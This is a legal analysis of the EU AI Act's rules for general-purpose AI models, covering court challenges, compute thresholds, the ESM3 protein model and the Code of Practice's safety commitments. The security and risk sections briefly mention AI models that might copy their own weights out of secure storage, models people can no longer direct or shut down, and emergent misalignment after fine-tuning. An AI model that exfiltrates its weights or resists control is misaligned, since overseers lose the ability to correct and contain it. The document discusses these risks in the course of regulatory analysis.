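In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that the Commission had good reasons for a common method, including transparency and equal treatment. But it found that the method was an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee and therefore belonged in the delegated act. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from the member states, and Parliament and the Council can object before the act enters into force. The Commission had avoided that scrutiny, so the court annulled the decision.

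Two of the Commission's failed defences are relevant to the AI Act. The Commission argued that the annex merely explained its reasoning, but the General Court of the European Union found that the annex's wording, content and length made it a general document, meant to apply to all providers. The Commission also said that putting a very detailed method in a delegated act would be "counter-productive", because it might need updating every year. The judges found that this did not excuse the Commission from following a clear instruction in the law. Defenders of codes likewise argue that AI changes too quickly for detailed legislation. That is a good reason for legislators to choose a flexible instrument, but it would not allow the Commission to replace an instrument they had prescribed.

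Meta won its case on the same grounds, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on both judgments, *Digital Services Act* (2025). Both companies still had to pay the fee, because the court found no error in that obligation and kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, so that the Commission could correct the method's legal basis. TikTok welcomed the ruling and said it would follow the development of the delegated act, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

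The Commission appealed to the Court of Justice, so the General Court's reasoning may not be final. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act* dates the appeal against Meta to 20 November 2025, and MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the EU's Official Journal published notices of both appeals. Meta has also challenged its 2025 fee, in a case filed on 4 February 2026, according to MLex's *Meta goes to EU court again*.

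The judgments support Ebers's general point that a reasonable rule can still be unlawful if the Commission puts it in the wrong kind of act. They do not show that the Code is unlawful, because the DSA obliged the Commission to use a delegated act and the annulled decisions made companies pay money. Chapter V of the AI Act requires no delegated act for the matters in the Code, and the Code does not bind anyone who declines to sign it.

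The Guidelines are a closer parallel. Article 53(5) of the AI Act empowers the Commission to adopt delegated acts on measurement and calculation methods for the technical documentation, particularly for computing resources and energy use. In July 2025 the Commission instead set out a method for counting training computation in the Guidelines. If it later based a binding decision on that method, a provider could make TikTok's argument. The Commission would have a reasonable answer, since Article 53(5) permits a delegated act but does not require one, and the Commission does not present the Guidelines as binding on providers. The outcome would probably depend on whether the Commission treated the method as one reading of the Act or applied it as a fixed rule.

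### Getting the Code or the Guidelines before a court

In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, says that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". Litigation could settle much of this uncertainty, but a provider that dislikes the Code or the Guidelines cannot simply ask a judge to annul them.

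Article 263 TFEU allows companies to seek the annulment of acts of EU institutions that produce binding legal effects, but not of recommendations or opinions. A company must normally also show that the act concerns it directly, and must sue within two months. The Code cannot be challenged this way, because independent experts wrote it and it is not binding. A challenge to the Commission's opinion of 1 August 2025 would run into the exclusion for opinions. The courts look at an act's substance as well as its title, so a provider could argue that the opinion has legal effects because it allows signatories to rely on the Code to show compliance under Article 53(4). But that effect benefits signatories, and a non-signatory would struggle to show that the opinion concerns it directly.

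The Guidelines are also hard to challenge in court because they are not binding. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice refused to review a Commission recommendation on online gambling because it had no binding effects, even though a member state had brought the case. The deadline for directly challenging the Code or the Guidelines, both published in 2025, has also passed.

An indirect challenge is possible in principle, because national courts can ask the Court of Justice whether an EU measure is valid. In *Fédération bancaire française* (2021), the Court agreed to examine European Banking Authority guidelines that a bank association could not have challenged directly, and upheld them after checking whether the authority had stayed within its powers. This route is harder for AI providers than for banks. National supervisors apply such guidelines to banks, but only the Commission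 enforces Chapter V, so the question would have to reach a national court through some other dispute, such as a copyright claim.

A provider's most realistic way to test the Commission's reading of the Act is to challenge a binding decision, such as a fine, before the General Court. The judges would interpret the articles themselves and would not have to follow the Code or the Guidelines. But the provider would have to risk an infringement finding to learn what the law means.

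Published guidance, however, does limit the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not depart from its own published rules of practice in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. The Guidelines resemble such rules, so a provider that relied on them and then faced a penalty under a stricter reading of the Act would have a respectable defence. The Code gives signatories a similar defence, since the Commission has declared it adequate and promised to supervise them by it. That defence is weaker because the Commission did not write the Code.

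## Which models are covered: computing thresholds and modified models

A company has to work out whether Chapter V covers its model before it can argue about the Code. The Act sets one threshold, 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025, "the Guidelines") add two more. All three thresholds are amounts of training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model.

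| Figure | Where it stands | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Article 51(2) of the Act | The model carries systemic risk |
| More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Guidelines | The model is general-purpose |
| More than one third of the original model's compute | Guidelines | A company that modifies a model has become a provider |

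The official pages show no change to any of these figures since July 2025. The European Commission's web edition of *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, marks no amendment from the Digital Omnibus. The download page for the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists only the version of 18 July 2025.

### From "significant generality" to 10^23

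Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. No article defines how much generality is significant. Recital 98 indicates that a model should qualify if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting parts of its own training data.

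The Commission turned this hint into a compute figure because compute rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of data, and because developers can estimate it fairly easily. It added the condition about language because it thought no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation draft with the final text, shows that the draft proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure tenfold because several of the small models behind the draft came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it thought these models were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

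The conversion is rough. The Commission tested the new threshold against eight unnamed models of very approximately a billion parameters. The largest has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens (words or pieces of words), yet its 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP put it below the threshold. A model with 600 million parameters is above it, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Recital 98 would very likely make the 3.8-billion-parameter model general-purpose, so in that case the Commission's threshold departs from the recital it builds on, in the developer's favour.

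The 10^23 FLOP threshold is also only an indication. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the threshold can still qualify if it "exceptionally" shows enough generality. The threshold makes the Act's term "significant generality" more specific, but many other figures would have fit the definition equally well.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management at Oxford, defend even the draft's 10^22 threshold as a decent proxy that gives companies a clear line. But they objected that the draft treated a model that only writes code as too narrow to count. They argue that code runs hospitals, trading systems and cars, so a model that writes it performs many distinct tasks, and that one developer can control the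 risks more cheaply than a thousand companies downstream. The Commission seems to have accepted this objection, since the final Guidelines don't list a coding model among their examples of narrow models, and a footnote counts code as text.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A model enters the systemic-risk tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets the first condition. The Commission's *Recital 111* describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" and 10^25 FLOP as an initial threshold, which the Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve.

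Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the day its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Providers reserve computing capacity long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the training compute before the main training run begins. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

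When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Actual or forecast benchmark scores are the obvious evidence. The Commission will not accept that safeguards have removed the risk, since it regards them as part of the provider's duty to mitigate it. The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments and end only when it tells the provider that it has accepted them.

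The Guidelines set a stricter standard for this right of rebuttal than the Act does, which is the closest they come to adding to its rules on classification. Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments", but the Commission says it will check whether those arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The word "manifestly" appears in the corresponding rule of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, but not in Article 52. A provider that lost a close case could reasonably argue in court that the Commission had raised the standard of proof without authority.

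The Commission can designate models that the compute threshold misses, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, compute, and the types of input and output. Recital 111 adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can reach. After six months, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. A provider whose model crosses the threshold also risks designation and a fine if it fails to notify the Commission.

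The criteria give the Commission a lot of discretion, and so does the phrase "most advanced models". Technology's Legal Edge notes that the standard is deliberately broad because the Commission expects it to evolve. The Commission says in the Guidelines that the phrase does not refer to a fixed level of capability. Hacker and Holweg think this kind of reading is a mistake. They argue that under a moving standard, GPT-4 could leave the tier when GPT-4o appeared, even though it had become no safer. They would tie the standard to the most advanced models of August 2024 or to a fairly stable capability level, and they note that the Act's compute threshold is fixed.

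Their worry is partly misplaced. The Commission compares a model with its rivals at the time of notification, and the Act provides for later reassessment only of designated models, so a model classified through the presumption has no obvious way to lose that status when a better one arrives. The moving standard matters more for new models. A developer that trains a model just above 10^25 in late 2026 can argue, with some force, that the model is far from the frontier. Hacker and Holweg would say that it poses the same risks as it would have in 2024.

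### Counting the operations

For large language models in which every parameter works on every token, the Guidelines offer an approximation: compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six consists of roughly two operations per parameter for processing a token and four for working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

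6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model's training compute is more than three times the systemic-risk threshold. Another company that modifies the model would become a provider if the modification used one third of the original training compute, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Developers may instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieve. On the Commission's assumptions for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations per second, half of them achieved), the same model would need about 20 million chip-hours. Providers may use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not bring a model at 3.6 × 10^25 below the threshold of 10^25, but an honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 could correspond to a true figure slightly above it.

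The formula covers only part of the compute used to develop a modern model. Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it makes exceptions, some of them large.

| Input | Commission's treatment | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data | Count all generation, including discarded samples | Generating 10 trillion tokens with a model of the same size, to keep 1 trillion, adds about 0.8 × 10^25 |
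| Publicly accessible synthetic data | Generation need not count | The same data adds nothing for its generation |
| Reward models, which score outputs during training | Training them need not count | None |
| Larger "parent" model from which a developer distils a smaller one | Training it need not count | None, whatever the parent cost |
| Parameters that stay inactive for a given token | Formula applies only to dense models | If 40 billion of the 400 billion are active, the total falls to about 0.36 × 10^25 |

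The compute used for reinforcement learning is the hardest to count. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model (a reward model) scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better attempts. The annex on compute does not name this method. The adjustments clearly count, and the attempts probably do too, including the failed ones, because they resemble discarded synthetic data. But the Commission excludes only the *training* of a reward model and does not say whether running one to score millions of attempts counts. Two careful engineers could therefore reach different totals, which supports the complaint that the rules are uncertain.

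### When a modifier becomes a provider

The one-third rule has a weaker basis in the Act than the other two figures. Article 25 makes a company the provider of a high-risk AI system if it substantially modifies that system, but has no such rule for models. Recital 97 says that modifying a model can produce a new one, and Recital 109 says that the duties after a modification should cover only the modification. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that one could read the Act as imposing no duties on modifiers, but they find the opposite reading much stronger, because without such duties a company could train a systemic-risk model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result.

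The Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and uses the one-third threshold as an indicator of such a change. Very few companies come close to that threshold. To reach 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with the 400-billion-parameter model, a modifier would have to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, one five-thousandth as much. The Commission tells companies that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and the Guidelines describe the rule as primarily forward-looking.

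A company that crosses the threshold by modifying an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and data, and apply a copyright policy to that data. If the model carries systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. If it cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, it must use a threshold of one third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24. In the example, that is little more than a quarter of the threshold that would apply if the compute were known, so customers face a stricter rule when a developer keeps its compute secret.

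The rule would be an odd addition to the Act, because its main effect is that thousands of companies have no provider duties. Hacker and Holweg criticise it for covering too few modifications. Even a small amount of fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model's behaviour changes sharply and unexpectedly. Other modifications, such as new standing instructions or a connection to a collection of documents, use no training compute.

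They propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding a "consequence scan", a short structured check of what could go wrong, borrowed from engineering. A company would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan revealed major risks. A model that looks up documents in an ordinary corporate archive would pass the scan, but one that draws on the files of a nuclear oversight agency probably would not.

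This test follows the risk more closely, but it would remove much of the certainty that makes the threshold useful. A small company would have to decide for itself which risks are major, and if it decided wrongly, it would breach duties it did not know it had. The present rule is also less rigid than their criticism suggests, because one third is only an indicator and the Commission could still treat a small but dangerous modification as a significant change. That flexibility answers some of the safety objection, but it also makes the threshold less reliable for companies below it.

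Hacker and Holweg were writing about the consultation draft, which they say also made a modifier a provider when the combined compute of the original model and the modification first crossed 10^25 FLOP. The final version is looser in this respect, because its section on modifiers has no such test. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the result exceeds the threshold, but the original developer never reached it and the modifier used well under a third of the original compute. The Commission could still argue that the modifier had made a significant change, even though the modification would fall below the Commission's own one-third indicator.

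### A biology model outside the rules

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger gap. ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters only through an online interface with safety filters.

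The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and says ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. The researchers made these judgements qualitatively, without measurements, and acknowledge that others consider such tools unlikely to increase real-world risk. The paper argues more convincingly that the law has a gap than that ESM3 is dangerous.

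The Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk only if the model is general-purpose, and the Act does not say whether generality within one field, such as protein biology, is enough. Recital 98 supports including ESM3, which has over a billion parameters. So do Recital 110, which lists lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks, and Annex XIII, which mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. However, Recital 99 gives text, audio, images and video as examples, and the reference to biological sequences could concern a broader model that also handles them. The Guidelines make the case for exclusion the stronger one, because their criteria call for language, images or video and they list models of "physical systems" among the narrow ones.

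The paper gets the training compute wrong, and the mistake affects its remedies. It gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, ten times the Commission's threshold. But training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the 771 billion tokens the paper reports takes about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, unless the developer repeated the data more than 150 times. The higher figure almost certainly belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. The smallest version is the downloadable one, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most. It falls below the compute threshold and also fails the language condition, so deleting that condition would not bring the model under the rules.

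In theory, the Commission could still use the quickest remedy that Qureshi and colleagues propose, which is to read "generality" more broadly, treat ESM3 as one of the exceptions that the Guidelines already allow, and then designate it. They would also like the Commission to revise the Guidelines, perhaps by adding a test for generality within a specialised field. Their other suggestions are to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose, and to use other laws, such as export controls. An amendment would be slow, but it is the cleanest solution, because stretching "general-purpose" to cover protein design would make the definition less predictable for every other specialist developer.

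### Which developers are left unsure

A model trained with several times 10^25 FLOP exceeds the threshold however its developer treats synthetic data, reward models or the 30% margin. The leading companies therefore have little ground for complaining that they cannot tell whether the heavier duties apply to their flagship models. They also cannot call the threshold overreach, because the Act sets it. The uncertainty mainly affects developers with totals near 10^25, companies that put very large amounts of further training into open models, and makers of specialist scientific models. Many of them are smaller and have fewer lawyers than the companies that have objected most loudly.

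The one real ambiguity for frontier developers is whether the small, cheap models they distil from their largest ones count as separate models. In its passage on a model's lifecycle, the Commission mentions distillation and says that whatever a provider develops after the main training run remains part of the same model. On that reading, the small model inherits the large one's systemic-risk status. But the annex on compute excludes the large model's training from the distilled model's total, which makes sense only if the distilled model can be a separate model with its own count, possibly far below 10^25. Hacker and Holweg would presume that a model distilled from one above the threshold has the same capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise. The Commission could resolve the ambiguity by adding a sentence to the next version of the Guidelines.

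## Safety duties: the Act's text compared with the Code's measures

The charge of overreach matters most for the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), because the chapter bases ten commitments, set out over 40 pages, on four short duties in the EU AI Act. *Article 55* of the Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

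Each commitment opens with the legal text it relies on. All ten cite Article 55(1), but none cites any of its four points individually. Commitment 4, on when a provider may go ahead with a model, cites only Article 55(1). Anyone who wants to test a measure against the Act must therefore first work out which duty it belongs to.

The legislators expected a detailed code. Under Article 56(2), the AI Office and the AI Board must aim for a code that covers the types of systemic risk and the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing them, including documentation. Under Recital 116, codes should also help to establish a taxonomy of these risks. The drafters therefore did not overreach merely by listing risks or prescribing procedures. But Article 56(2) covers only ways of carrying out the existing duties, so it gives the drafters no power to widen them.

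The table matches the main measures with the point of Article 55(1) that fits best and with any other supporting text.

| Measure in the Code | Text it can rely on | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety and security framework | Art. 55(1)(b), Recital 114 | Specification |
| Forecasts of when future models will reach higher risk tiers | Art. 55(1)(b) | Arguable |
| Four risks that every signatory assesses | Art. 55(1)(b), Art. 56(2), Recital 110 | Specification |
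| Going ahead only if risks are acceptable by the provider's own criteria | Art. 55(1)(b) | Arguable, probably specification |
| Contents of the model report | Art. 55(1), Annex XI | Mostly specification |
| Sending that report to the AI Office unasked | Art. 56(5) | Arguable |
| News of research advances that change the risk landscape | Art. 55(1)(b) | Arguable, close to addition |
| Security against defined attackers | Art. 55(1)(d), Recital 115 | Specification |
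| Incident reports within 2, 10 or 15 days | Art. 55(1)(c), Recital 115 | Specification |
| Reports within 5 days of security breaches that cause none of the harms listed in the Act | None | Addition |
| Internal responsibilities | Art. 55(1)(b), Recital 114 | Specification |
| Healthy risk culture, including treatment of whistleblowers | Recital 114, Art. 87 | Arguable |
| Outside evaluators before release | Art. 55(1)(a), Recital 114, Annex XI | Arguable |
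| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Art. 55(1)(b), Recital 114 | Arguable, close to addition |

### The written framework and the four listed risks

Under Commitment 1 of the Code, each signatory must write a framework describing how it assesses and mitigates systemic risks. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of approval, and reassess the framework at least once a year. Recital 114 of the Act gives "risk-management policies, such as accountability and governance processes" as an example of how providers should assess and mitigate risks continuously. A written framework is an obvious way for a provider to perform that duty and to prove that it has done so.

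The framework's forecasts are harder to tie to the Act's text. For each risk, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest danger level any of its existing models has reached. Article 55 concerns the risks of a provider's models, but these forecasts are about models that may not exist yet. The drafters' best answer is that safeguards take time to build, so a company that doesn't look ahead won't have them ready in time.

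Signatories identify risks on two tracks. On the first, they compile their own list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and keep those that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. On the second, they always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging;
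- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, where a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls these four risks a "mandatory floor". A signatory also writes scenarios for every risk it identifies. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, describes these scenarios as a way to anticipate how the risk could arise in practice.

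Three of the four risks come almost directly from the Act's Recital 110, which refers to lower barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to offensive cyber capabilities, and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Harmful manipulation matches the recital less closely, because the recital refers to disinformation that threatens democratic values, while the Code would also cover the use of a model to manipulate a single minister. Still, the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole", which is easily broad enough to include harmful manipulation.

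Recital 110 also lists bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. The drafters left these out of the four mandatory risks, so a signatory considers them only on the first track and may conclude that they are not systemic. The Code therefore requires less than the recital would support. Civil society groups complained about such narrowing during the drafting. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said of the third draft that the range of risks had shrunk and that the safeguards were "considerably diluted from the first draft". The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, thought the same draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

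In the first track, the examples that signatories must draw on include "non-human welfare", which appears in neither the Act's definition of systemic risk nor Recital 110. This has very little practical effect, since a company only has to consider the example when it compiles its list, but critics could fairly ask why the Code includes it.

### When a provider may go ahead

Under Measure 4.1, a provider divides each of the four listed risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for problems such as weak testing or safeguards that users learn to bypass. Measure 4.2 lets the provider develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model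 if necessary, and assess the risks again.

Article 55(1)(b) obliges providers to mitigate risks but does not specify how much risk may remain. The omission looks deliberate, because the legislators did include a test of acceptability for high-risk AI systems in Article 9(5), which requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable". The Code nevertheless seems to borrow this test for models, since it follows Article 9(5) even in treating each risk and the overall risk separately.

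A duty to mitigate needs an end point. Without one, a provider could satisfy the article with a token safeguard, or a regulator could keep demanding more. The Code requires an end point and lets the provider set it. The provider does not need the AI Office's approval, so the measure does not create a licensing system. A court would probably see this as specifying the existing duty, but the argument is weaker here than for the other parts of the risk assessment, and the drafters weakened it further by citing only Article 55(1).

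### Reports to the AI Office

A signatory gives the AI Office a model report by the day it releases the model. The report must justify the decision to proceed, describe the evaluations and safeguards, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A signatory that the AI Office believes is acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies a shorter one in the meantime.

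Most of these contents have a basis in the EU AI Act's Annex XI, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to document their evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria and metrics. The samples are a modest extension of that. The basis for the timing is more doubtful, because Article 53(1)(a) obliges providers to hand over documentation when the AI Office asks for it, whereas signatories hand over the report without being asked. The Code cites Article 56(5), which requires the AI Office to aim for regular reporting by participants in a code. Automatic reporting therefore has a basis in the Act, but only for companies that take part. This gives some support to CCIA Europe's complaint that signatories are worse off than non-signatories, although the Commission can request the same information from non-signatories too.

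Google Germany objected to the six-monthly reports in the second draft. The final Code keeps a six-monthly update, but only for a company's most capable models. It waives the update if the model has not changed, if the company will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed assessment.

Measure 7.5 goes further by requiring information that helps the AI Office understand material changes in the "systemic risk landscape", such as newly discovered ways of improving models or much more efficient designs. This would help a regulator see where the technology is heading. But Article 55(1)(b) concerns risks from the provider's own model, and a training method that rivals might one day copy is only loosely connected to those risks. Such a method is also the kind of trade secret that Google said it was worried about exposing. Article 78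 requires the Commission to keep such information confidential, which reduces the harm but does not provide the missing legal basis.

### Security levels and incident deadlines

Article 55(1)(d) requires "adequate" security but does not specify which attackers it must withstand. Measure 6.1 has each provider set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. The Code's glossary describes the outsiders as roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no existing access to the company. Insiders include AI models that might copy their own weights out of secure storage. An appendix lists safeguards such as multi-factor authentication, encryption of the weights and background checks on staff, and a provider may replace these with others that achieve the same objectives.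 Recital 115 already refers to model theft, leaks and physical access controls, so this part of the chapter has firm support in the Act.

The Code is more lenient than the Act in one respect, because it exempts a model from the whole security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. This is sensible, since stealing the weaker model would gain a thief little. But Article 55(1)(d) applies to every model with systemic risk and contains no such exemption. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory that relied on the exemption could keep every commitment and still, in theory, breach the Act. Industry has complained much less about this exemption than about measures that exceed the Act.

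For incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed limits, which run from the time the provider learns that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
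| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The limits of two, ten and fifteen days match those that Article 73 sets for providers of high-risk AI systems. The drafters evidently applied the legislators' own view of what counts as prompt to models, which is among the safest ways to make the duty specific.

The five-day limit has no counterpart in Article 73. Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, and lists the same harms as the other three rows of the table. A theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone does not meet that definition, unless the theft itself counts as serious harm to property. The five-day category is therefore the clearest addition in the chapter. It has a good practical justification, since stolen weights cannot be recalled and a regulator would want to know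 before anyone misuses them, but that is a reason to amend the Act's definition.

The category may also be weak, because the Code's glossary says the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading of the same term. A signatory could argue that a breach outside Article 3(49)'s definition is not a serious incident and needs no report. The AI Office would surely disagree, and a company that had just lost its model weights would have five days to decide whether it had to report the breach.

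### Internal responsibilities and whistleblowers

Measure 8.1, on who manages systemic risk within a company, sets out a detailed model arrangement with a board committee for oversight and a senior risk officer who does not also run research or products. This arrangement is a safe harbour, so a company that adopts it automatically fulfils the measure, but other companies can organise themselves differently. The measure spells out what the Act already requires, because Recital 114 refers to "accountability and governance processes" and a company cannot mitigate a risk that no one there is responsible for.

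The Code does little for whistleblowers. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against them. In the final text, non-retaliation and an annual reminder to staff about the company's whistleblower policy are two of seven examples of a healthy risk culture under Measure 8.3. Signatories promise to promote such a culture but not to follow each example, and even this promise is hard to derive from a duty to assess and mitigate risks. Article 87 of the Act gives whistleblowers firmer protection by applying the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act.

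In a statement printed with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs listed whistleblower protection among the remaining legal gaps and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel. They also mentioned "challenging legal constraints". Ebers had compared the draft to a Trojan horse for reshaping the Act according to political preferences. The treatment of whistleblowers, however, suggests that by July 2025 the drafters were leaving out measures they wanted because the Act did not support them.

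The number of safety commitments also fell between March and July, from 16 in the third draft, by the European Commission's count, to ten in the final chapter. Much of this was reorganisation, so the drop overstates how much the drafters cut. For example, outside assessors no longer have a separate commitment, but most of its substance moved to an appendix on model evaluations and a measure on monitoring after release.

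### Does the Act require outside evaluators?

CCIA Europe gave external evaluation as its example of a disproportionate safety measure, and Martin Ebers gave it as his first example of overreach. In his article for Verfassungsblog, Ebers criticised Commitment II.11 of the third draft, which obliged providers to obtain external assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before releasing a model. He argued that Article 55(1)(a) and Recital 114 call for adversarial testing but do not require independent external risk assessments.

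The recital is less one-sided than his summary of it. It says that providers should test their models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Annex XI similarly requires providers to describe, where applicable, their measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing". The legislators plainly had outside testers in mind, and Ebers went too far when he wrote that the Act does not provide for external evaluators. But both texts allow a provider to test thoroughly with its own staff instead, and neither makes outside testing the normal rule. Annex XI is binding, unlike the recital, but it only governs what a provider must document.

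The Act's drafting history and other articles support Ebers. Parliament's June 2023 proposal on foundation models mentioned involving independent experts as one suitable method, but the final articles on providers' duties omit the phrase. Article 43 requires an outside body to check some biometric systems, so the legislators could be explicit when they wanted a third party. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A critic can reasonably argue that the Act already contains a procedure for compulsory outside evaluation and leaves it to the Commission to start one.

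Supporters of the measure rely mainly on its purpose. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong interest in finding it safe, and outsiders do not share that interest. The Ada Lovelace Institute called external assessment "a critical mechanism to ensure meaningful scrutiny". The words "as appropriate" also support the measure, because the drafters could conclude that outside testing is usually appropriate for the most capable models. Supporters could add that evaluations must reflect the state of the art, but in Article 55(1)(a) that requirement covers protocols and tools, not who uses them.

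The final Code is narrower than the draft that Ebers criticised. Under Appendix 3.5, with two exceptions, outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own tests. They no longer assess the systemic risk as a whole, and the provider alone decides whether that risk is acceptable.

The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full assessment. The provider must also know it well, which in practice usually means having built it. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the provider must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could therefore qualify, but a new flagship sold for its greater capabilities generally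 could not.

The second exception applies when a provider looks for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and cannot appoint any. It may then release the model without them, but must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it judges whether the risks are acceptable. A provider might be tempted to search half-heartedly, but it must justify its use of the exception in the model report.

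The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the Code's third draft because it made it harder for providers to opt out of outside assessment than the second draft had. Four months later, the drafters kept outside testing as the default but removed outside risk assessment. The removed part was the furthest from the Act's wording, since Recital 114 and Annex XI refer only to external testing.

Signatories must give evaluators adequate access and time. Access may include the model's internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards, but the Code does not specify which kind of access is adequate for which risk. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days in most cases. An evaluator must also have no "financial" dependence on the signatory. A small testing organisation that earns most of its income from one developer might fail that condition, and small organisations do much of this work.

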